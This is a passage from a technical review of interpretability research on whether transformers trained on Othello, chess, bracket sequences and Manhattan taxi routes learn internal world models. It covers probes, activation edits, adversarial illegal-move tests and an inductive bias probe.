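The network trained on 20 million synthetic games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. It still made illegal moves on sequences it had never seen just 0.02% of the time.

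They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares that the probes got wrong, at the best layer for each network:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Synthetic games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probes barely beat the untrained baseline, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form.

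Next they edited the board state encoded in the activations. They picked a square, say E6 with a white disk, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified the square as black. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onward, because later layers bring in unedited information from earlier moves and can undo a change made at a single layer. They then took the network's top N moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal moves left out.

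Over 1,000 cases, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, while the unedited network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the same edited boards. These errors come in pairs, so 0.12 means about one wrong move per 17 boards. In another 1,000 cases, the edited network averaged 0.06 errors on edited boards that no legal game can reach, so memorized sequences can't explain its predictions there.

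A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the network encodes the board linearly, with each disk represented as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than as black or white. A linear probe trained with these labels got 99.6% of squares right on the synthetic network.

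How well a linear probe reads the board depends on how the disks are labeled. Let m be +1 for a disk belonging to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disk, and let p be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disk's color is then c = m × p, with +1 for black. A linear probe can add multiples of m and p, but it can't multiply them. So even if a network stores m perfectly, a linear probe trained to classify disks as black or white will recover almost nothing about their color.

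The linear code also made editing simpler. To change a disk from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine" direction to the residual stream at each layer. This gave 0.10 errors on average, about the same as the original method. They could also erase a disk by adding the "empty" direction, with 0.02 errors.

From about the middle of the game, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough by then, since the board is filling up and an empty square is more likely to be legal. But editing the board representation still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

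In 2026, Garg computed the missing floor for the same network. The simple summary recorded who had placed each disk and how long ago, but ignored flips. A predictor using only that summary classified 80% of squares correctly as black, white or empty, and even a linear predictor got 76%. The linear black-or-white probe got 74.5%, lower than both. So the small advantage that the linear probes had over an untrained network in 2022 was not evidence that Othello-GPT computes flips, and comparison with the untrained network alone couldn't have shown this.

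With mine-or-theirs labels, the linear probe reached 98.6% accuracy, recovering 92% of the gap between the 81% floor and perfect accuracy, so the claim that it can read the state clearly holds up. Garg's nonlinear black-or-white probe recovered only 45%, but it was trained on a much smaller dataset than the original. The 98.3% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported would recover about 91% against the same floor.

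### One algorithm or many local rules

Othello-GPT represents the board in its activations and uses it to predict moves, but this doesn't explain how it computes the board. An ordinary program would go through the moves one by one, flipping disks as it goes, but Othello-GPT's eight layers are too few to do this for a 60-move game.

One proposal is that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that are each right most of the time. Researchers who traced its neurons in 2024 found one such rule in the first two layers. If someone has played A4, and B4 and C4 aren't empty, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". The rule misfires when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers have to correct it. In later layers, they also found single neurons that respond to specific lines of disks that make a given move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and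 neurons in three of the later layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*. They trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on all the synthetic games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, but the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's. The mapped activations were often very similar to the second model's, with a cosine similarity of up to 97.2%, and they consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes.

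High similarity between networks is weak evidence that they track the board, because the comparison never involves the true board. Two networks could align well because both record which squares the players have used, the kind of information behind Garg's floor. The aligned models had also trained on only 20,000 games each. With that much training data, Bart and Mistral, the pair that scored 97.2%, chose illegal moves in synthetic games 32% and 34% of the time, so networks can be highly similar without having learned the rules.

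The neuron-level work is better evidence about how the network computes the board, but it doesn't rule out a compact algorithm, because any algorithm that runs in parallel on a fixed number of layers may look like a long list of local checks. The two views are also more compatible than they sound, since a network can assemble a mostly correct board from imperfect rules. The flaws in those rules would matter most on unusual boards, where several rules could fail together.

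*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) examined the rules directly. The synthetic network first generated 1,000 games by sampling moves from its probabilities, and 115 of the games contained an illegal move. Roughly 0.2% of the sampled moves were illegal, about 20 times the error rate of the network's top choices.

They then took real games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the activations at that move. The probes separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 78% when the probes also had to classify which rule was broken, and it was lowest for moves to occupied squares. This is odd because the rule against such moves is the simplest, and Nanda and colleagues could read whether a square was empty with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention block. Perhaps the network has no general check for legality. But its training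 data also contained no illegal moves, so training would have done little to make it record them.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labels. It measures how much the activations change from one turn to the next, since they tend to change less than usual around an illegal move. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranks the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. They leave causal tests to later work, so these results don't establish that the network uses legality information when it chooses a move.

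### Forcing chess models into illegal moves

Results for chess are less favorable than those for Othello. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the chess engine Stockfish, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. All the models used the GPT-2 design with 86 million parameters.

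The first objective was ordinary next-token prediction. The second, the *distribution* objective, trained the model to give equal probability to every legal next token, so that it wouldn't confuse bad moves with illegal ones. The other two added a linear board probe to each of these and trained it together with the model.

They tested whether a model is *sound*, meaning that its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence. This is less demanding than recovering a DFA, because a sound model doesn't have to accept every legal move. In each test, the attacker plays white, starting after ten moves from a training game, and the model answers as black. The attacker always plays legally and wins if the model breaks a rule. There were five ways for it to choose its moves:

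- *Illegal-move attack*: the move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.
- *Board-error attack*: the move after which the board probe makes the largest error.
- *Adversarial detour*: the legal move that the model considers least likely, as in the taxi experiment.
- *Random*: any legal move.
- *Model's own move*: the legal move that the model considers most likely.

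The table gives the percentage of 1,000 games in which the attacker succeeded. The last two columns are for the next-token model trained on Lichess games, first with the normal start and then after 60 random moves:

| Attack | Random games, next token | Same, with probe | Random games, distribution | Same, with probe | Lichess | Lichess, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal move | 97 | 98 | 99 | 99 | about 39 | 86 |
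| Board error | 54 | 53 | 81 | 76 | 6 | 25 |
| Adversarial detour | 52 | 39 | 90 | 88 | 7 | 37 |
| Random | 67 | 70 | 87 | 84 | 11 | 50 |
| Model's own move | 17 | 19 | 90 | 85 | 29 | 35 |

(The random-game columns are for the largest dataset, with 10 million games.)

None of the 24 models was sound. The models trained on the three largest datasets of their kinds made legal moves at least 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games, yet the illegal-move attack beat every model trained on random games at least 97% of the time. The attack succeeds much less often against the Lichess model, unless the game starts from an unusual position. Balogh and Jelasity think the model normally steers play back toward the kind of game it was trained on.

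The table is partly misleading about the distribution objective, which looks worse there even though models trained on it usually lasted longer. Against random play, the one trained on 10 million games survived an average of 131 moves, compared with 107 for its next-token counterpart. Many models then failed just after move 150, the length of the longest training games. The rules of chess don't change at that point, so something other than the board causes the failure. Also, about half of the illegal-move attack's wins against the next-token model in the first column came from the model wrongly declaring the game over, rather than moving a piece illegally.

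### A decoded chessboard with little influence

The board-error attack increased the probe's errors, but for all 12 models trained on random games, it was worse than random moves at causing illegal moves. If the models used the board that the probe reads to choose their moves, disrupting that board should have been a good way to cause illegal ones.

Making the board easier to read didn't help either. On the largest set of random games, joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to nearly 100%, and the illegal-move attack succeeded just as often as before. (The 95.5% is itself flattering, because most squares are empty. On squares that had a piece, or where the probe reported one, accuracy was 88.1%.)

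Balogh and Jelasity also checked whether the illegal moves were legal on the decoded board, as they often should be if the model was using a wrong board. For the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, only 14% of the illegal moves under the board-error attack were legal on the decoded board. The figure was 2% for the Lichess model with a joint probe. It was higher for models trained on the small datasets, reaching 58% in one case, so a wrong board may explain more of their mistakes.

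Finally, they compared the change in activations that would improve the next-token prediction with the change that would improve the probe's answer. The directions of these two changes were almost perpendicular in every model. This isn't strong evidence by itself, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular.

An accurate board in the final layer doesn't ensure that a chess model's moves are legal, but the evidence doesn't establish Balogh and Jelasity's broader conclusion that the decoded board has no causal role in most of the models. Their probes read the last layer, where the model may have already finished using the board, whereas the Othello edits began in the middle of the network. The chess tests are also indirect, because they never change the decoded board inside the model to see whether its move changes. An attack that maximizes the probe's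 total error might only cause errors about pieces that don't matter for the next move.

### Brackets: a small case with a known answer

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on balanced brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. It is clear what a model needs to know for this task, because closing a bracket correctly only requires finding the most recent one that is still open.

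In the residual stream after the second layer, linear probes could partly read the current depth (the correlation with the true depth was 0.67) and, less well, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. To test whether the model used the distance information, Sharma and colleagues removed it by subtracting the part of the activations that lay along the probe's directions:

h′ = h − Ph

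Here h is the activation vector and P projects it onto those directions. Removing eight such directions lowered accuracy on closing brackets by 1.5 percentage points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5 points. Removing depth also had almost no effect. But blocking the second layer's attention to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by about 97 points in the harder versions of the task, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4 points.

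Although a probe could read the depth and distance, the model could close brackets without them. But when Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys that control attention in the second layer, attention to the matching bracket dropped by 78 to 89 points. Those directions apparently determined where the model attended, and what remained of them in the stream afterward no longer mattered. The chess probes may also have read information that the model had already used.

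The accuracy score measures whether the model closes the right type of bracket, which does not depend on depth. Depth does determine whether another opening bracket is legal, since the training sequences never go more than ten deep, so removing it might have done more damage on a test of legality.

### What a probe can reveal about a mismatch

If a state is *missing*, a probe for it should score no higher than the floor. However, a failed probe is only evidence that the state is missing in the form the researcher tried. The linear black-or-white probe failed on Othello-GPT even though the network represented the board accurately in a different form.

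*Merged* states are easy to overlook in an average. If a network treats positions 3 and 4 on the five-position line as the same, a probe can still be right 80% of the time, so it's better to look at which states the probe confuses. Scores for single squares have a similar problem, since the state in Othello is the whole board. If errors on different squares were independent, a probe with 98.3% accuracy per square would get all 64 squares right only a third of the time. (Real errors probably cluster, which would make that figure higher.)

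A probe can almost entirely miss the opposite fault, in which the network treats one state as several. Because the probe is trained on the true labels, it can learn to map several different activation patterns to the same board. This may be why a probe can read the board fairly well from the championship network, even though that network scored zero on compression. To check, one could train a probe on boards reached through one set of openings and test it on the same boards reached through others.

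To find *wrong transitions*, a researcher can decode the state before and after a move, apply the move to the earlier state under the true rules, and compare the result with the later state. If the decoded state was right before the move and wrong after it, the error is new. If it was already wrong and the change follows the rules, the network has carried an old error forward. Li and colleagues found that squares in Othello-GPT were harder to decode just after they had changed, which hints at a problem with updates.

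*Unused* state is the only mismatch that a probe alone can't establish. If the probe decodes the board correctly but the model makes an illegal move, there is good reason to suspect that the model isn't using the state. Confirming this requires editing the state at a layer where the network could still act on it, then checking an output whose correct value depends on the state.

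## Inside the taxi model: an accurate map and unreliable localization

The random-walk taxi model's routes imply a Manhattan with many false streets. Either an inaccurate map or repeated errors in tracking the taxi's location could produce such routes. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues published an analysis of the model's activations that helps to distinguish these explanations. They found an accurate map, and they traced most of the illegal turns to moments when the model confused the taxi's current intersection with others.

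### One direction for each intersection

Before looking for a map in a network, you need to know how the network represents a single intersection. Beckmann and colleagues used a simple method called *difference in means*. For each intersection v, they collected residual-stream vectors from many moments when a taxi was at v and averaged them to get a center, cᵥ. They then subtracted the overall average, c̄:

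uᵥ = cᵥ − c̄

The direction uᵥ captures what "taxi at v" adds to a typical state. Rides through v have different origins, destinations and turns, and averaging cancels most of these differences. You decode the taxi's position in a new ride by finding the center nearest to the current vector. A linear probe instead learns the weights that best separate the intersections.

At layer 18 of the model's 48, the nearest center belonged to the correct intersection for 99.7% of about 200,000 states from new rides, compared with 98.1% for a linear probe. This average could hide some badly represented intersections, so the researchers also scored each intersection separately. In another 6,000 rides, the method was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of the intersections and 78% accurate for the worst one.

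A linear function of these directions also predicts the latitude and longitude of new intersections almost perfectly (R² = 0.988, compared with about 0.5 for an untrained network). The researchers did not test whether the model uses these coordinates.

### Teleporting the taxi

To test whether the model uses these directions to choose its turns, Beckmann and colleagues made an edit they call teleportation. Take a destination that is one move from two intersections, X and T, and suppose the taxi has to go north from X but west from T. The taxi drives one move from its origin to X. At layer 11, the researchers subtract the direction for X and add the direction for T:

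h ← h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

The input tokens stay the same. The edit succeeds if the model's next turn is west, which would take a taxi at T to the destination.

Teleportation produced the intended turn in 93% of 200 test cases. The model never made that turn without an edit, and made it only 8% of the time when the researchers used directions for random intersections. They then ran all 24,877 suitable cases, which covered 4,202 intersections. Teleportation worked in more than half of the cases for 94% of the intersections, and at least once for 99.3%. The 99.3% figure is less impressive because each intersection had about six cases on average and needed only one success. Directions from a linear probe worked at most 59% of the time.

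### From intersections to streets

A map also needs streets, so it must represent which exits each intersection has and where they lead. If you feed an intersection's center at layer 31 straight into the model's output layer, the turns that get a probability above 1% are exactly the legal ones for 99.4% of intersections. This doesn't test where each exit leads, so Beckmann and colleagues ran two more tests.

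In the *street steering test*, they replaced the earlier states in a short prompt with averages, so that the prompt described no particular ride. They then added the direction for one intersection, gave the model a move such as N, and checked which of the 4,516 intersection directions grew most at the next token. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

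The *street probing test* used eight linear probes, one for each compass direction. Each probe predicted, from the model's state during an ordinary ride, which intersection a move in that direction would lead to. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training, and 0.03% of the time in a control with shuffled answers.

The steering test is the better evidence, because the network's own layers have to compute the effect of the move. A probe trained on real streets might predict the next corner partly from the city's layout. The 76.6% steering score may understate how many streets the model encodes, because the test gives it only one past position, which is unusual for it. As a smaller model trained, its top-five steering score fell from 59% to 32% while its street probes and its routes kept improving. The researchers therefore treat a high steering score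 as good evidence that a model encodes streets, and a low one as inconclusive.

### How the model keeps track of the taxi

At every move, the model builds on its earlier estimates of the taxi's position rather than recomputing it from the origin and the full list of turns. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information at every move except the latest. The share of current intersections they could decode fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping the most recent past position raised it to 60.0%, keeping six raised it to 91.7%, and keeping twenty raised it to 99.2%. When they instead erased the information about which turns the taxi had made, the share was still 99.0%.

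This *look-back window* is between a recurrent network's running state and a lookup of old tokens. Each token carries an estimate of where the taxi was, and attention combines several of these estimates. The model can't pass one estimate along from move to move, because it would run out of layers long before the end of a 90-move ride.

### A compass for the destination

Knowing the legal turns isn't enough to reach a destination. For that, the model uses what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, a two-dimensional plane in the residual stream that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. To find it, they removed the average effect of each intersection, sorted the states into 16 groups by the bearing of the destination, and averaged each group. If μ_b is the average for group b and θ_b is its bearing, the two axes are:

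v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b

v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b

The angle of a new state in this plane gives the bearing, with a median error of 18.1°. The researchers could also steer the taxi by setting this compass to a chosen bearing. The taxi's course over the next 12 moves was typically within about 18° of that bearing.

Removing the compass made the model much worse at reaching its destination, though it still made legal moves. For trips that started 18 to 32 moves from the destination, the share that reached it fell from 94% to 23%, while more than 99% of the moves stayed legal. Even for trips of three to six moves, success fell from 100% to 68%. Removing a random plane instead made almost no difference. A model could therefore score perfectly on a test of legal turns and still rarely reach its destination.

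Another direction controls how much the taxi wanders. The model was trained only on random walks, and its routes to the destination averaged 3.7 times the shortest possible length. An edit along this direction cut the average to 1.26 times for routes that ended at the destination, though the share that ended there fell from 95% to 89%. The model was apparently already able to give much more direct routes than it did.

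### How a wrong intersection takes over

The map is accurate, but the model stores its intersections in *superposition*, meaning that it packs many features into a small space along overlapping directions. 90% of the variation among the 4,516 intersection directions lies in 244 dimensions, and the average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbor is 48°. According to *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026), superposition usually causes interference, in which an active feature also produces a small false activation along the others.

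A little arithmetic shows when this becomes a problem. Let w be the strength of the signal for the taxi's true intersection. Another intersection, whose direction is at an angle θ to the true one, automatically gets an activation of w cos θ. If noise adds n to that, the wrong intersection becomes more active than the true one when

n > w(1 − cos θ)

A strong signal therefore makes the model less likely to confuse intersections, and those with similar directions are the easiest to confuse. Beckmann and colleagues restored the signal to a strength of 509 in some of their repairs. At that strength, it would take noise of 316 for the model to mistake the correct intersection for one whose direction has a cosine of 0.38 with it. When such a mistake led to an illegal move, the signal had typically dropped to 244, and noise of 151 was enough.

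In one possible failure, the taxi has made 70 moves and is still 25 moves from its destination, so the signal for its true intersection, A, is weak. Noise makes another intersection, B, the most active. B has a west exit that A lacks. The mechanism that promotes legal moves now promotes B's exits, and the compass promotes west because the destination lies that way, so the model picks a turn that doesn't exist at A.

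Long rides that are still far from their destination are rare in training. States at least 60 moves into a ride and at least 20 from the destination make up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides. When the model drives between random pairs of intersections, as it did for the map reconstruction, they make up 5.4% of the states but account for 57.4% of the illegal moves. The signal is also weaker on unlikely routes and at intersections whose directions overlap with many others. Changing only the destination token from a nearby place to a distant one weakened the signal in 86.5% of cases, and it isn't clear why.

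Beckmann and colleagues also produced these failures on purpose. When they weakened the signal and added noise in states where the model had the right position, it started making illegal moves. In 400 other such states, they steered the model toward a specific wrong intersection. At full strength, this made the model's top move illegal 48% of the time, and every one of those moves was legal at the intersection they had steered toward. Steering in random directions made the top move illegal 12% of the time. This is strong evidence that a wrong position can cause an illegal turn even when the map is right.

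### Kinds of failure

The researchers sorted 1,681 illegal moves from the routes between random pairs:

| Category | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Full corruption | 28.7% | The true signal nearly disappears, and an unrelated intersection becomes the most active |
| Fatal slip | 24.7% | An intersection with a partly similar direction becomes the most active |
| Silent slip | 23.9% | The true intersection is the most active, but others promote moves that are illegal there |
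| Give-up slip | 16.2% | A feature that promotes stopping is active, and the position is noisy |
| Unlucky draw | 6.0% | Illegal moves had a total probability below 0.1%, but random sampling picked one |
| Unclassified | 0.5% | None of the above |

The exact shares depend on cutoffs that the researchers chose. For example, a cosine of 0.2 separates fatal slips from full corruption.

Next, they removed everything except the true signal from the position part of the activations. This cut the probability on illegal moves by 80% in fatal slips, 90% in silent slips, 63% in full corruption and 74% in give-up slips. Random edits of the same size reduced it much less. Because the repair gives the model the correct position, it can't explain where the noise came from, but it confirms that most of the error passes through the position signal.

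Decoding can miss silent slips, because a decoder that reports the most active intersection would get the position right even though the state is already corrupted enough to produce an illegal move. The researchers could decode the taxi's position 99% of the time on the routes between random pairs, but the state may have been corrupted more often than that figure suggests.

### Why many slips do no harm

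Slips are more common than illegal moves because the model often confuses intersections that have the same exits. This version of Manhattan has 104 sets of legal moves, and intersections that share a set tend to have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues call this *affordance packing* (an affordance is an action that a situation allows). About 91% of intersections are closer to the average of the group that shares their legal moves than to any other group's average. This figure is slightly inflated because each intersection counts toward its own group's average. The nearest neighbor has the same legal moves in 61% of cases.

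At the restored signal strength of 509, noise of 178 would be enough to make the model mistake the true intersection for one whose cosine with it is 0.65, but a cosine of 0.08 would require noise of 468. Mild noise therefore tends to make the model confuse intersections that allow the same turns. In the typical slip that the model recovered from, the wrong intersection had a cosine of 0.65 with the true one and the same legal moves.

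The model can then use the look-back window to correct itself. On long routes, the wrong intersection was the most active at 1.5% of moves, and the model returned to the right one within five moves about two thirds of the time. Recovery depends on older positions. When the model normally recovered on the next move, limiting it to the last three positions cut its accuracy to 43.5%, compared with 74% in similar cases without a slip.

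A small experiment suggests that this grouping isn't specific to Manhattan. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025), Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on random walks through 4 × 4 grids. By the middle layers, the model had organized the squares by coordinates. In the last two layers, it grouped them by legal moves instead, with all the central squares in one cluster and each corner in its own. Overlap can also help when features tend to occur together, because interference between them can then reinforce the correct signal (*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, 2026).

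This protection covers only the next move. If the model continues from the wrong intersection, a turn that is legal now may take the taxi to an intersection with different exits, or the route may end in the wrong place without breaking a rule. Vafa and colleagues also consider this kind of grouping a weakness when someone reuses a model for a new task.

### The three original tests, reconsidered

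Slips in localization plausibly explain the false streets on the reconstructed map. These slips can last for several moves, unlike the isolated errors in the control that Vafa and colleagues used. Some routes also failed without an illegal turn, because the model wanders like the random walks it trained on and often can't finish a long trip within its 99-move limit. The most direct check would be to redraw the map from routes generated with the position repaired. The new map would probably contain far fewer false streets.

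In the detour test, a single forced move does little damage. The position signal changed about as much after forced moves as after the model's own moves. Repeated forcing causes the damage, because the model's least likely legal move almost always leads away from the destination. After 60 moves, the taxi was typically still about 30 moves away. Around a third of states in the detour test were at least 40 moves into the ride and at least 20 moves from the destination, compared with 0.4% in ordinary rides. Full corruption accounted for about half of the failures.

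The compression test was supposed to check whether a model treats two histories of the same state alike. Beckmann and colleagues decoded the position at the end of each prefix in 146 pairs and got the correct intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Silent slips show that correct decoding doesn't guarantee a healthy state. But the signals at the end of the prefixes were strong, and the two signals in a pair differed in strength about as much in the pairs that passed as in those that failed.

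A second experiment makes the point more clearly. The researchers took 60 pairs of 12-move routes and changed nothing but the destination:

| Distance to destination (moves) | Compression score | Illegal moves per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| 12–20 | 0.93 | 0.11 |
| 31–45 | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| 46–60 | 0.40 | 4.45 |
| 61–99 | 0.17 | 9.18 |

If the model had represented the two routes as leading to different places, it should have failed for nearby destinations too. But it almost always passed when the trip was short. The low score mostly reflects mistakes the model makes later, during long continuations.

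Early in training, the compression score can be misleading in the opposite direction. After 200 updates, a smaller model scored 0.40, not far below the original model, even though only 1.8% of its long routes avoided illegal turns. The model was consistent because it made the same errors after both prefixes.

### How much repairing the position helps

If the model's only problem is losing its place, constantly reminding it of its true position should fix nearly everything. Beckmann and colleagues tried this by adding the direction for the true intersection at layer 11 after every move:

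| Test | Before | After | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes between random pairs without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
| Successful routes with detours | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

Localization seems to explain most of the illegal turns on routes between random pairs. The other two results are much less convincing. In the detour test, the model normally made an illegal move on about 26% of routes. If it had avoided all of these moves and then reached the destination, success would have risen by about 26 percentage points, but it rose by 9.

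Some of this shortfall may come from the repair itself, which strengthens the true signal at one layer by a fixed amount and leaves the noise in place. About 11% of detour routes also fail because the model stops in the wrong place, and representing its position correctly may not prevent this. Compression is an even stricter test.

There is also evidence of a problem outside the position signal. In 32 give-up cases, the researchers reduced the unusually high activity elsewhere in the residual stream. This lowered the probability of an illegal move by 15 percentage points more than random edits did, even though the position stayed noisy. So there is good evidence that poor localization contributes to all three kinds of failure, but it hasn't been shown to cause most of the failures in the detour and compression tests.

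### What the original findings still support

*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that researchers who claim a model lacks a robust world model should either look inside it or give a reason to think that their behavioral tests bring out everything it can do. The original taxi study did neither for the random-walk model, apart from a probe whose results suggested that it did have a world model. MIT reported in 2024 that the model gave directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city", which now looks wrong for the random-walk model.

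Vafa and colleagues can still maintain that the taxi model didn't recover Manhattan by their definition, that it is unreliable under heavy detours, and that near-perfect scores on legal turns hid this unreliability. A passenger would end up in the wrong place whether the model had a bad map or misread a good one.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a world model. If the term means a map of the intersections and streets, the random-walk model has an accurate one. But a coherent state representation also has to update correctly after each move, and the model's updates become unreliable on long rides far from the destination.

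### The shortest-path models

The original verdict holds up better for the two models trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues turned their tests into *mechanistic indicators*, which measure separate abilities inside a model, and applied them to several taxi models. The small random-walk model in this table comes from Teoh and colleagues, who trained it for longer:

| Indicator | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks, large | Random walks, small |
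|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| Street probe accuracy | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% | 81.9% |
| Intersections with the exact legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% | 96.9% |
| Error when steering by the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° | 17.3° |
| Success with adversarial detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% | 77.5% |

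The 12.7% in the first row and the 91% from the original study measure different things, though both come from the same model. The 91% is how often a probe identified the current intersection, averaged over examples, so it gives more weight to busy intersections. The 12.7% is the share of intersections that reach a 90% threshold, and it comes from difference in means instead of a trained probe. When the researchers compared the two methods on the shortest-path model, the probe was right 92.3% of the time and difference in means 53.9%.

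The model contains a lot of information about the taxi's position, but not as one consistent direction per intersection. The probe read the position better, but its directions didn't give better control. Teleportation worked 20.5% of the time with probe directions and 35.5% with difference in means, compared with 2.5% without an edit. In the random-walk models, it worked more than 80% of the time.

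These tests could miss a map in another form, just as the black-or-white probe missed Othello-GPT's board. The row for legal moves may also penalize models that learned to avoid wasteful turns. Even so, the low street scores, weak teleportation and near-total failure on detours all suggest a poor map.

Both models do have a fairly good compass. They may get by with a sense of direction and a partial knowledge of common routes, which would explain why they do well on ordinary trips and fail after a detour. Baumgartner and colleagues found a similar contrast on their small grids. From layer 8 onward, the random-walk model no longer needed the directions of past moves to complete a loop, while the shortest-path models relied on them throughout. (Their models also differed in the task they trained on, so the routes may not be the only cause.)

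Models that handle detours better don't always have better maps. The small random-walk model outperforms the large one on detours, although teleportation and street probing work less well on it. It tracks its location more reliably. On long routes, it activates the wrong intersection at 0.56% of moves, compared with 1.52% for the large model, possibly because it was trained for longer.

### What the model learns first

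To see how these abilities develop, Beckmann and colleagues trained another model with the small design on random walks and examined it along the way:

| Training updates | Exact legal moves | Compass error | Intersections decoded | Street probe | Long routes without an illegal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 38.6% | 32.9° | 3.8% | 12.3% | 2.9% |
| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 8.8% | 20.5% | 3.3% |
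| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 59.4% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 97.6% | 74.9% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 82.6% | 95.0% |

(The compass error here is for reading the bearing or steering by it at a fixed layer, where random guessing would give 90°.)

After 1,500 updates, the average state at most intersections encoded the right exits, and the compass worked reasonably well. But the model could reliably identify fewer than one in ten intersections, and almost all of its long routes failed. The routes improved only as the model learned to tell intersections apart, and it learned the streets even more slowly.

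This order may explain how affordance packing arises. The model seems to sort intersections by their legal moves first, which quickly improves its predictions, and then separate them within each group. The share of intersections closest to their own group's average peaked at 98% after 10,000 updates and fell to 89% by the end of training. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the grouping survives partly because it limits the damage from slips. That seems reasonable, but they followed only one training run, and the grouping could also just be left over from the early stage.

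## Fine-tuning on new functions of state

People often reuse a trained network for a task it never trained on. Someone might fine-tune a model of taxi routes to estimate fares, or a model of Othello moves to judge who is ahead. The answers to such tasks depend on the state, but they aren't legal next tokens. In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues built a test around this kind of reuse and called it the *inductive bias probe*. (It has little in common with a linear probe, because it changes the network's weights instead of reading its activations.)

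An *inductive bias* is a learner's tendency to choose certain kinds of functions when several fit the data. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner beats any other on average over all possible functions, so a learner can only do well on problems that suit its bias. A world model narrows the choice to functions that give the same answer whenever the state is the same. A network that has learned the world model should favor these functions after only a few examples.

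### Random labels for states

For a world with a finite number of states, the probe works like this:

1. Flip a coin for each state and label it 0 or 1. All histories that end in a state share its label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 histories and their labels.
3. Have the fine-tuned copy label a set of held-out histories.
4. Repeat this with new coin flips until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
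5. Check how often pairs of histories get the same label from the same copy.

The probe doesn't score the labels for correctness, because a state may not appear in the 100 examples, and then either label is reasonable. But two histories that end in that state should still get the same label.

Let m(x; D) be the label that a history x gets after fine-tuning on dataset D, and let φ(x) be the state that x reaches. The two scores are the *inductive bias towards respecting state* (R-IB) and the *inductive bias towards distinguishing state* (D-IB):

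R-IB = P( m(x; D) = m(x′; D) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x; D) = m(x′; D) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

On the five-position line, suppose that four fine-tuned copies give these labels:

| Copy | "R, stay" (position 4) | "L, R, R" (position 4) | "stay" (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two histories reach the same position, and three of the four copies give them the same label, so R-IB is 0.75. Each of them also forms a pair with "stay", which reaches a different position. These two pairs give eight comparisons across the four copies, and the labels differ in three of them, so D-IB is 0.375.

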